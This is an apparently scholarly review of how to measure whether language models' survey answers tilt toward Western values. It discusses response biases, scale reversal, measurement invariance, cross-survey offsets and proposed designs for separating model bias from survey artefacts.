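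The bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. Meyer and colleagues added 24 scales and tasks on risk, for a total of 29 instruments with different shares of reversed items. The higher that share, the more weakly an instrument's items correlated with one another, and this relationship was much stronger among models (r = −0.95) than among people (r = −0.41). For the models, instruments with few or no reversed items had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 to 0.96, which would normally count as excellent. In balanced instruments, the correlations between items fell to about zero. The five gender statements that Lomazzi tested are all worded in the same direction, so a high alpha on them would not be evidence that models have a consistent view of gender.

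The 81–90% figure is a share of the differences between models, so it has the same limitation as the noise-to-signal ratio and does not show that 81–90% of a Western tilt is bias. If all models had identical values and slightly different biases, the share would be 100%, but their common values could still be much closer to Sweden's than to Jordan's. The models' personality scores were mostly close to the midpoint, which gives little sign of a strong shared disposition. Models might share values more strongly than personality traits, since developers train them more deliberately on what to say about equality or minorities than on whether they like parties.

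Giving models personas changes the result. In the Lithuanian study, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found a negative correlation between forward and reversed items in all 31 models they checked, as in people. They calculated each correlation across simulated employees within one model, and the persona descriptions gave those employees different attitudes. The two studies are compatible because models can answer differently as an enthusiast and as a sceptic when told which one to play, while differences between models without personas are mostly bias.

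### No single correction for agreeing

People tend to agree with statements, but the evidence on whether models do is mixed. In a 2023 study by Sühr and colleagues, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 often agreed with opposite statements about their personality. GPT-4 tended to agree more than 89% of a million people who had taken the same test online, and the other two models agreed even more.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, got a different result with legal texts. He asked five models to choose between two options, for example whether a contract clause is valid or void, and then rephrased the choice as a yes-or-no question. In English, the models answered "no" 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen the equivalent second option. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

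Braun's counts for English questions suggest that the models tend to reject whatever a question proposes. This explanation fits the counts better than his conclusion that the models are biased towards the word "no", whatever it implies. When GPT-4o had two options to choose from, it rejected the first in 1,265 of 3,394 questions. It rejected that option 2,145 times when asked whether it was true. When asked whether it disagreed with the option, it said "yes" 1,918 times, whereas a bias towards "no" should have pushed this number below 1,265. All five models show the same pattern. Under either explanation, the models don't show the human habit of agreeing, so a correction developed for people could make their answers worse. Researchers have to measure the bias for each model, preferably on the questions of interest, because Braun's legal tasks had correct answers, which values questions lack.

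### A minimum protocol

Five precautions would catch most of these problems. They are cheap compared with new interviews.

1. Use the survey's own wording and answer options, including any middle category. Nguyen and Ahmad had at first asked about the "role" of God instead of God's importance, to get round refusals by AceGPT. That one change raised the median noise-to-signal ratio on the question from 0.95 to 1.45.
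2. Draw at least ten answers to every prompt, with the random variation that ordinary users get. A single answer gives no estimate of noise.
3. Use about ten rewordings of the introduction and at least two tones, and report the spread of the results as well as the average. Khan and colleagues recommend registering such choices in advance, so that nobody can pick the prompt with the most striking result.
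4. Ask every question with the scale in both directions, and add opposite statements where the answers run from agreement to disagreement.
5. Report refusals separately for each question and prompt. Counting them as midpoint answers, as Sühr and colleagues did with GPT-4, invents a moderate opinion.

The fourth step needs both a reversed scale and opposite statements because they detect different faults. Reversing the scale exposes a preference for high numbers but not a tendency to agree, because a model that always picks "agree" will pick it wherever it appears on the scale. Only an opposite statement reveals that tendency. Meyer and colleagues found that reversing the scale for the whole questionnaire at once does not solve the problem either, because a preference for high numbers still affects all items in the same way.

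For a single question, the two versions can be combined. On a scale with *K* points, let *x* be the answer to the original version and *x′* the answer when the numbers run the other way. If a preference for high or low numbers simply adds to the answer, then

$$\text{content} = \frac{x + (K + 1 - x')}{2}, \qquad \text{number preference} = \frac{x + x' - (K + 1)}{2}$$

On the homosexuality question, a model that answers 10 on the original scale and 3 on the reversed one has a content score of 9 and a number preference of 1. A model that answers 10 both times has a content score of 5.5 and a number preference of 4.5, so its original answer gives no information about tolerance. GPT-4o's thirty answers of 10 don't rule out this second case, because Nguyen and Ahmad never reversed the scale. Other questions offer a partial check. On the map's questionnaire, high numbers mean tolerance of homosexuality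 and abortion but also a strong belief in the importance of God, so a model that merely preferred high numbers would look both permissive and devout.

With ten questions, two scale directions, ten rewordings, two tones and ten draws, the protocol takes 4,000 short requests per model, plus those for opposite statements. The researcher can then calculate the regional gap for each combination of wording, tone and scale direction, and report how often the gap changes sign. If a model refuses a question, the researcher can calculate the gap twice, with the missing answer set to each end of the scale, to see whether the refusal could matter. The range between the two results would be wide for Llama 3.1-8B, which refused two of the questions that separate countries most.

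## Designs that separate the two explanations, and what remains of the Western tilt

Even when a model answers consistently, a regional gap can come from the model or from the survey. Five designs help to tell which. The quickest takes an afternoon with existing data, and the most demanding requires new interviews in several countries.

| Design | What it needs | What it can rule out | What it misses |
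|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore on questions that passed an invariance test | Existing data | Faults in single questions | Faults that all the questions share |
| Calculate the shift that would erase the gap | Existing data, and a yardstick for realistic shifts | Measurement as the whole explanation of a large gap | The actual size of the shift |
| Put a human country in the model's place | Existing data | Low scores that a country gets with everyone | Shifts common to a whole region |
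| Repeat the comparison with another survey programme | New answers from the model | Faults of one questionnaire | Habits that people carry from survey to survey |
| Give people and models the same vignettes | New interviews | Different standards for using the scale | Vignettes that people understand differently |

Anyone can do the second calculation from published figures, and existing studies already cover part of the fourth design. No study of language models appears to have used the other three, so they are proposals.

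### Rescoring on questions that passed

A researcher can recompute a model's agreement scores using only the questions that have proved comparable. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark that scores models on Welzel's emancipative values, accepts Sokolov's finding that only the choice questions, on divorce, abortion and homosexuality, are comparable across cultural zones. These three questions are therefore the obvious ones to use, with results reported separately for the Muslim-majority countries where the homosexuality question behaved differently.

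The researcher should report three gaps, because rescoring changes the topic as well as the measurement. In this invented example, each gap is the average agreement score for Western countries minus the average for the other countries.

| Questions | Human means | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| All | Recorded | 0.12 |
| Choice questions only | Recorded | 0.20 |
| Choice questions only | Equated | 0.17 |

The correction reduced the tilt by 0.03, and the change of topic added 0.08. Someone who reported only the first and last rows would wrongly conclude that better measurement had increased the tilt. Yang and Ma found a similar pattern in data on trust in scientists, where dropping half the questions changed countries' positions more than aligning the rest did.

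The result would also be weak evidence about values in general. Sexual morality is the topic on which GPT-4o-mini stayed near typical Western answers in every language Vicario and colleagues tried, so a tilt may be larger on these questions than on most others.

### The shift that would erase a gap

Suppose that a model answers *m* and that two countries have recorded means $\bar{y}_A$ and $\bar{y}_B$. The model is closer to A by

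$$G = |m - \bar{y}_B| - |m - \bar{y}_A|$$

Removing this gap requires correcting B's mean toward the model by at least *G*. In the earlier example, B's shift of 0.5 was too small to erase a gap of 0.9 but large enough to reverse one of 0.3.

When the model's answer is above both countries' means, *G* equals the difference between those means, and measurement would have to account for all of it. For GPT-4o's answer on homosexuality, Jordan's mean would have to shift by 5.4 to 8.1 points on a ten-point scale to match Sweden's. A question about something else entirely could cause a shift that large, as the Vietnamese question on army rule did, but a habit of choosing low numbers could not.

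Averages over many questions have much smaller gaps. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, the models' average score was 0.0896 higher with Swedes than with Bulgarians. The score divides each distance by the number of answer options, so on a six-point question this gap is 0.54 points. If the expected answer moves by 0.7 points for each standard deviation of the construct, the shift that erases the gap is

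$$\frac{0.0896 \times 6}{0.7} \approx 0.77 \text{ standard deviations}$$

This is a minimum, because a shift that moves some respondents away from the model moves others towards it. The loading of 0.7 is an assumption, and a weaker loading would raise the result.

Sweden and Bulgaria are the extremes in that study. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages is 0.0249, so two countries picked at random typically differ by √2 times that, or 0.035. On the same assumptions, a shift of 0.30 standard deviations would erase this gap.

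### How far the same population moves between surveys

Judging whether shifts of 0.30 or 0.77 are realistic requires populations that more than one survey has measured. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, from September 2026, has the largest collection. It combines nine cross-national survey programmes with 23 national election studies and places 1.14 million people on common scales.

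The researchers first matched questions that seemed to measure the same thing and recoded the answers to run from 0 to 1 in the same direction. This left 1,299 distinct items. Correcting the direction of 277 source questions changed the estimates more than any choice of statistical model. Only 134 items appear in two or more survey programmes, and these provide all the links between people who answered different questionnaires.

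The researchers then fitted a graded response model for each of four dimensions: social liberalism, economic left-right, democratic commitment and anti-elite sentiment. Zero on each scale is the position of the world's median respondent, and one unit is a standard deviation among people worldwide. Every item has the same parameters in every country.

The items' discriminations correlated between regions at 0.91 for anti-elite sentiment, 0.57 for economic left-right and only 0.28 for social liberalism. Democratic commitment had too few items in common for the check. The result for social liberalism is weakest in the Middle East and North Africa, where it matters most for a Western tilt. The discriminations there correlated at −0.05 with those for the whole sample, so the study does not show how these items work in that region.

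Most countries took part in several survey programmes, and the results for the same country differ between programmes. On social liberalism, respondents in the eleventh round of the European Social Survey are on average 0.61 standard deviations more conservative than those in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, and they are more conservative in all eight countries the two surveys share. The largest average gap is 0.69, between the national election studies and the 2018 round of the International Social Survey Programme. The median gap between programmes is 0.31, while consecutive waves of a programme that repeats its questions differ by only 0.05 to 0.11.

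The questions therefore seem to matter more than the year or the organisation. The International Social Survey Programme is an exception that supports this reading, because its main topic changes from year to year and its 2018 and 2023 rounds differ by 0.53. But this is a single case, and a formal test was not possible because 198 of the 219 items on social liberalism appear in only one programme.

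The table compares these figures with other shifts in human data. The last two show how much King and colleagues' vignettes changed the differences between countries.

| Comparison | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Consecutive waves with the same questions | 0.05–0.11 |
| Median country's move after adjusting for programme, social liberalism | 0.17 |
| Different programmes, same country | 0.31 (median), up to 0.69 averaged over countries, 0.78 in Iceland |
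| Self-rated eyesight, China and Slovakia | About 0.46 |
| Say in government, China and Mexico | 1.03 |

A shift of 0.30 is about as large as the median gap between programmes, so measurement could account for the whole difference between two typical European countries. The shift of 0.77 needed to explain the difference between Sweden and Bulgaria is larger than any programme gap averaged over countries, though in Iceland alone the national election study and the European Social Survey differ by 0.78. The correction for political say is even larger, but it applies to only one question, about people's own lives. A measurement fault of 0.77 would have to move Bulgarians' answers away from the models' answers on average across 45 questions, which is unlikely but possible.

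Programme gaps are only a rough yardstick for regional gaps, because they compare questionnaires rather than countries. An offset that is the same in every country doesn't change a regional gap, but one that varies between countries distorts it. The programme gaps do vary, since they keep the same sign in only about four out of five countries, but the order of countries on social liberalism after the adjustment still correlated at 0.91 with the original order.

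The offsets do more harm when different regions answer different surveys. If a researcher scored Europeans on the European Social Survey and everyone else on the World Values Survey, the 0.61 offset would make Europeans look more conservative than they would on a common questionnaire. This matters because country averages on social liberalism are close together, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.3. That estimate follows from an average spread of 0.52 within countries and the fact that only 24% of the variation in people's positions lies between countries.

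### Placing a language model on the 141-country scale

Because the researchers estimated the item parameters from people alone and then fixed them, they can score a model without moving anyone else. For every possible position η, they calculate how probable the model's answers would be for a person there. They multiply this by the share of people expected at that position, and take the weighted average:

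$$\hat\eta_m = \frac{\sum_g \eta_g\,\phi(\eta_g)\prod_j P_j(y_{mj}\mid\eta_g)}{\sum_g \phi(\eta_g)\prod_j P_j(y_{mj}\mid\eta_g)}$$

Here *g* runs over 61 points between −4 and 4, φ is the normal distribution, and $P_j$ is the probability of the model's answer to item *j*. The estimate stays close to zero when there are few answers, so a model that refuses most questions will look more moderate than its remaining answers suggest.

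Kaufman, Ibrahim and colleagues have placed 65 language models this way in a companion paper, *Locating LLM expressed ideology in the global distribution of political attitudes*. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* quotes its findings that one model is at the 31st percentile of world opinion and that, in 74 of the 137 countries compared, one model's social views are more liberal than those of 75% of people. In the other 63 countries, a quarter or more of the population is at least as liberal as the model. This tilt is smaller than a large distance on the cultural map suggests, because the comparison includes the liberals in conservative countries.

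Uncertainty in the scale makes these placements uncertain too. On a normal distribution, the 31st percentile is half a standard deviation below the median. An offset of 0.31 standard deviations, the median gap between programmes, could put the model anywhere from the 21st to the 43rd percentile. An offset of 0.69 could widen that range to between the 12th and the 58th.

The method also assumes that survey items work the same way for models as for people. Sühr and colleagues would reject that assumption if parameters estimated from models differed significantly from those estimated from people, but the method doesn't test for this because it fixes the parameters at human values.

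The same data allow a test that doesn't need equal intercepts. Social and economic views correlate at 0.70 among Americans, but at −0.015 in the median country. A researcher could have a model answer as several hundred different Kenyans or Brazilians and calculate the correlation between the two sets of views. A correlation near 0.70 would mean that the model combines other nationalities' opinions the way Americans do. A shift in a country's intercepts cannot produce this result, because adding a constant to everyone's answers leaves the correlation unchanged. Unequal loadings could still affect the correlation, but hardly enough to raise it from near zero to 0.70.

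### A human country in the model's place

Some countries may score low whatever the researcher compares them with. The researcher can test this by treating the typical answers of people in one country as if they came from a model and computing the same scores. The figures below are invented.

| In the model's place | Score with Western countries | Score with other countries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
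| Language model | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| A Western country | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| A non-Western country, case 1 | 0.68 | 0.76 | −0.08 |
| A non-Western country, case 2 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.07 |

In case 1, the non-Western country is closer to its neighbours than to the West, so the scoring does not inevitably give the region low scores. In case 2, even a country from the region is closer to the West than to its neighbours. Something about the region's data is lowering its scores with every country or model compared to it, so most of the model's gap of 0.11 is not evidence of bias in the model.

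One cause of case 2 is disagreement within a country. Israel and South Korea have almost the same average on social liberalism in the 141-country data, at 0.08 and 0.10, but the standard deviation is 0.78 in Israel and 0.30 in South Korea. If opinions follow a normal distribution, a model at their common average would be an average of 0.62 from Israeli respondents and 0.24 from South Korean respondents. A score that compares the model with each respondent would show a much larger distance for Israel, although the model is equally close to both countries' averages.

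The design cannot detect an intercept shift that a whole region shares. If something lowers the answers in Jordan and Egypt by the same amount, the two countries still match each other perfectly, as in case 1, but appear farther from the model than they are.

The human scores also provide a scale for judging the size of the gap. In Libovický's calculations, the distance between Germany and Iran was nearly eight times that between the United States and Britain. If a model's scores with two countries differ by less than two neighbouring populations usually do, the order of those countries is not worth interpreting.

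### Ten models and the European Social Survey

Most evidence for the tilt comes from the World Values Survey. *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, from August 2026, repeats the comparison with data from another survey programme. It uses answers from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, collected in 2023 and 2024. The questions cover trust, politics, climate change, gender equality and tolerance of gay people, and include Schwartz's 21 value portraits.

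The researchers asked the models each question 20 times in English, using the survey's wording and scale, and kept the most frequent answer. The ten models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, with one Mistral model counted twice because it ran at two levels of reasoning. They dropped eight questions because at least one model had refused them every time.

The models were closest to people in Scandinavia and central Europe, and farthest from those in some Balkan and Baltic countries. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria (0.0896) was larger than the gap within any of the 15 social characteristics. The largest of those, 0.051, separated Protestants from Muslims and Orthodox Christians. People who found it easiest to live on their household income scored 0.0385 higher than those who found it hardest, and women scored 0.0095 higher than men.

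Bulgaria might score low because it has fewer people of the kind that models resemble, such as graduates and people with high incomes. To test this, the researchers reweighted each country to have the social make-up of the whole sample. They used a machine-learning model to predict a person's country from the 15 characteristics *X*, and gave person *p* the weight

$$w_p = \frac{s_p}{\hat{P}(\text{country of } p \mid X_p)}$$

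where $s_p$ is the survey's own weight. With equal survey weights, a Bulgarian whose characteristics suggest a 5% chance of living in Bulgaria counts ten times as much as one with a 50% chance. If social make-up explained the gaps between countries, the country averages would move together.

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation between countries | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.745 | 0.0205 | 0.0188 |
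| Mistral Large | 0.708 | 0.0168 | 0.0143 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.703 | 0.0315 | 0.0294 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.608 | 0.0231 | 0.0228 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.581 | 0.0249 | 0.0241 |

Reweighting reduced the differences only slightly, by 1% to 15% across the ten models, and the reduction was not statistically significant for six of them. If people with less schooling use answer scales differently, giving every country the same mix of schooling should remove that effect too. Because the differences shrank so little, the effect can explain only a small part of the gaps between European countries. The evidence is weaker for religion, because the reweighted countries still differed noticeably in denomination, the characteristic with the largest gap.

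Habits that everyone in a country shares are a separate matter, and the researchers checked one of them, the tendency to choose the ends of the scale. They measured the average distance of each person's answers from the midpoint and plotted it against the person's agreement score. For two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large, people with more extreme answers had clearly lower agreement scores. (The main text names Opus 4.7 instead of Opus 4.6.) Both models tend to answer near the middle, so people with extreme answers are necessarily far from them.

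The researchers conclude that extreme answering does not explain their main findings, and the table supports this. Mistral Large has the smallest differences between countries and Opus 4.6 the largest, so answering near the middle does not by itself produce a large country gap. However, the three highest average scores may be partly due to moderate answers, since they belong to the models that the paper describes, in one part or another, as favouring the middle.

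A second check used an imaginary model that always chooses the midpoint. Because it has no opinions, any difference in its scores between two groups comes from how spread out their answers are. Some social groups did score differently, though not in the pattern the real models showed. The published baseline covers only social groups, not countries. Calculating it for Sweden and Bulgaria would need no new data and would show how much of the 0.0896 a model without opinions would produce.

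Country also mattered less on Schwartz's portraits, the questions with the best record in invariance tests. On the full set of questions, country alone explained from 7.3% (Mistral Large) to 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in people's scores. On the portraits alone, it explained much less for the models from OpenAI and DeepSeek and for Mistral's medium-sized model. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, for which country still explained far more than the social characteristics did.

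One would expect this if faulty questions had inflated the country effect. But the portraits also ask about abstract goals, such as helping others or being successful, and countries may really differ less on these than on gay adoption or European unification. The researchers suggest that the wider set of questions partly captures each country's political climate. The portraits could show which explanation is right only if researchers limited them to countries that pass the scalar test.

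The study therefore shows that a tilt exists outside the World Values Survey and is not mainly due to social make-up. It cannot show that the two programmes give the same result for the same countries, because earlier studies used other models and a wider range of countries. A proposed stricter version would give one set of models both questionnaires for the countries that both programmes cover.

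### American answers or local ones

Rystrøm and colleagues asked whether a model that writes in Danish, Dutch or Portuguese reflects the views of people who speak that language or those of Americans. They tested three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, and three sizes of Google's Gemma 2.

Rystrøm and colleagues gave models prompts that described a researcher interviewing ten representative citizens about a topic, and asked them to summarise what the citizens said rather than give their own opinions. No prompt named a country. The study covered 35 topics from the World Values Survey, with 300 prompts per model and language. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled each imaginary citizen as for or against, and the researchers correlated the share in favour with the share in real populations.

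| Language of the prompt | Models closer to Americans than to local people |
|---|---|
| English | 6 of 6 |
| Dutch | 5 of 6 |
| Danish | 3 of 6 |
| Portuguese | 0 of 6 |

For English, "local" means other countries with native speakers. The best correlations with a population were only about 0.4, and the models were less consistent than samples of human answers. A model's consistency predicted its agreement score better than its skill in the language did, and a 0.1 increase in consistency went with a 0.06 increase in agreement.

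These results are not quite evidence of a Western tilt, because Denmark and the Netherlands are Western too. A model can be closer to Americans than to the Dutch and still be much closer to the Dutch than to Jordanians. The results do count against one measurement explanation. If the American data were easier to match, the models should have favoured Americans in Portuguese as well. But the local populations change with the language, so the contrast between Dutch and Portuguese could still come from the Dutch, Portuguese or Brazilian data.

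Keeping the two countries fixed would remove most of this doubt. With *S* for the agreement score, a researcher could calculate

$$D = (S_{\text{US}} - S_{\text{NL}})_{\text{Dutch}} - (S_{\text{US}} - S_{\text{NL}})_{\text{English}}$$

Both brackets use the same American and Dutch survey data, so a fault in either dataset largely cancels. A negative *D* would mean that writing in Dutch moves the model's answers closer to those of Dutch respondents. It would not show whether the remaining tilt towards American answers is real, because any tilt that is the same in both languages cancels along with the survey faults.

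### The same vignettes for people and models

None of the cheaper designs can detect a national habit in how people answer if it affects every question in every survey. Vignettes can, but using them for questions about values requires new interviews.

A study of gender attitudes could describe three families who divide paid work and childcare differently. People in Sweden, Jordan and Japan would rate how traditional each family is, then rate their own views on the same scale. The model would do the same in each country's language. If Jordanians rated a family "modern" and Swedes and the model rated the same family "traditional", the researcher would know that they use the scale differently, and could instead compare everyone's position relative to the three families.

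A first study need not be large, since King and colleagues interviewed only about 1,000 people in two countries. It should begin by testing whether people understand the vignettes the same way, because if they don't, the corrected gap would be no more reliable than the original. Hirve and colleagues found that people did not understand vignettes about health the same way.

A cheap pilot study could use King and colleagues' existing vignettes about political influence. A model has no vote, so it cannot sensibly rate its own say in government, but it can rate Alison and Moses, two people in the vignettes, in Chinese and Spanish. Comparing its ratings with those of the Chinese and Mexican respondents would show whose standard it is closer to.

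### Which parts of the tilt survive

How well the tilt holds up depends mainly on the size of the gap and on the topic.

| Finding | Evidence in its favour | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| On sexual morality, models are closer to Sweden than to Jordan | Any shift that erased the gap would be implausibly large; similar answers in many languages | Equated means for the choice questions; reversed answer scales |
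| Models are on the self-expression side of the cultural map | Ten of the twelve models in Nguyen and Ahmad; the other two refused too many questions to have a position | A human country in the model's place; comparable questions |
| Models are closer to Sweden than to Bulgaria | Ten models; little change after reweighting | Equal intercepts; a midpoint baseline by country; prompts in local languages |
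| Models are closer to one typical European country than to another | None that excludes a shift of 0.3 standard deviations | All five designs |
| Models are closer to Americans than to the Dutch or Danes | Five of six models in Dutch, three of six in Danish | The same two countries in both languages |
| Models forecast answers worse in some countries than in others | Twelve models from 2026 | Another survey programme |

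The first finding is the most secure but covers a narrow set of questions. The second is broader but less certain. Even if the models' positions are stable, the countries' positions may not be comparable, and ordinary changes of tone moved some models by more than two units.

Forecasting errors need no correction for unequal measurement. Abels and colleagues had twelve models predict average answers to World Values Survey questions in ten countries. When the prompt named only the country, the models did relatively well for Britain and significantly worse for countries such as Ghana. Describing individual respondents' values in the prompt narrowed that difference considerably. But the descriptions came from the respondents' answers to the same survey, so they may have conveyed answering habits as well as values.

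The broad claim that models share the values of Western populations across most topics still needs a comparison in which the same countries, questions and models pass all the tests together. The European Social Survey is the most practical place to start, since its value portraits have a record of metric invariance and its data are public. Without new interviews, a researcher could restrict the comparison to countries with equal intercepts, add the midpoint baseline and ask the models in each country's language. That would settle the question only for Europe. In the Middle East and North Africa, where the reported distances are largest, the questions on social liberalism have not been shown to measure the same thing as elsewhere.
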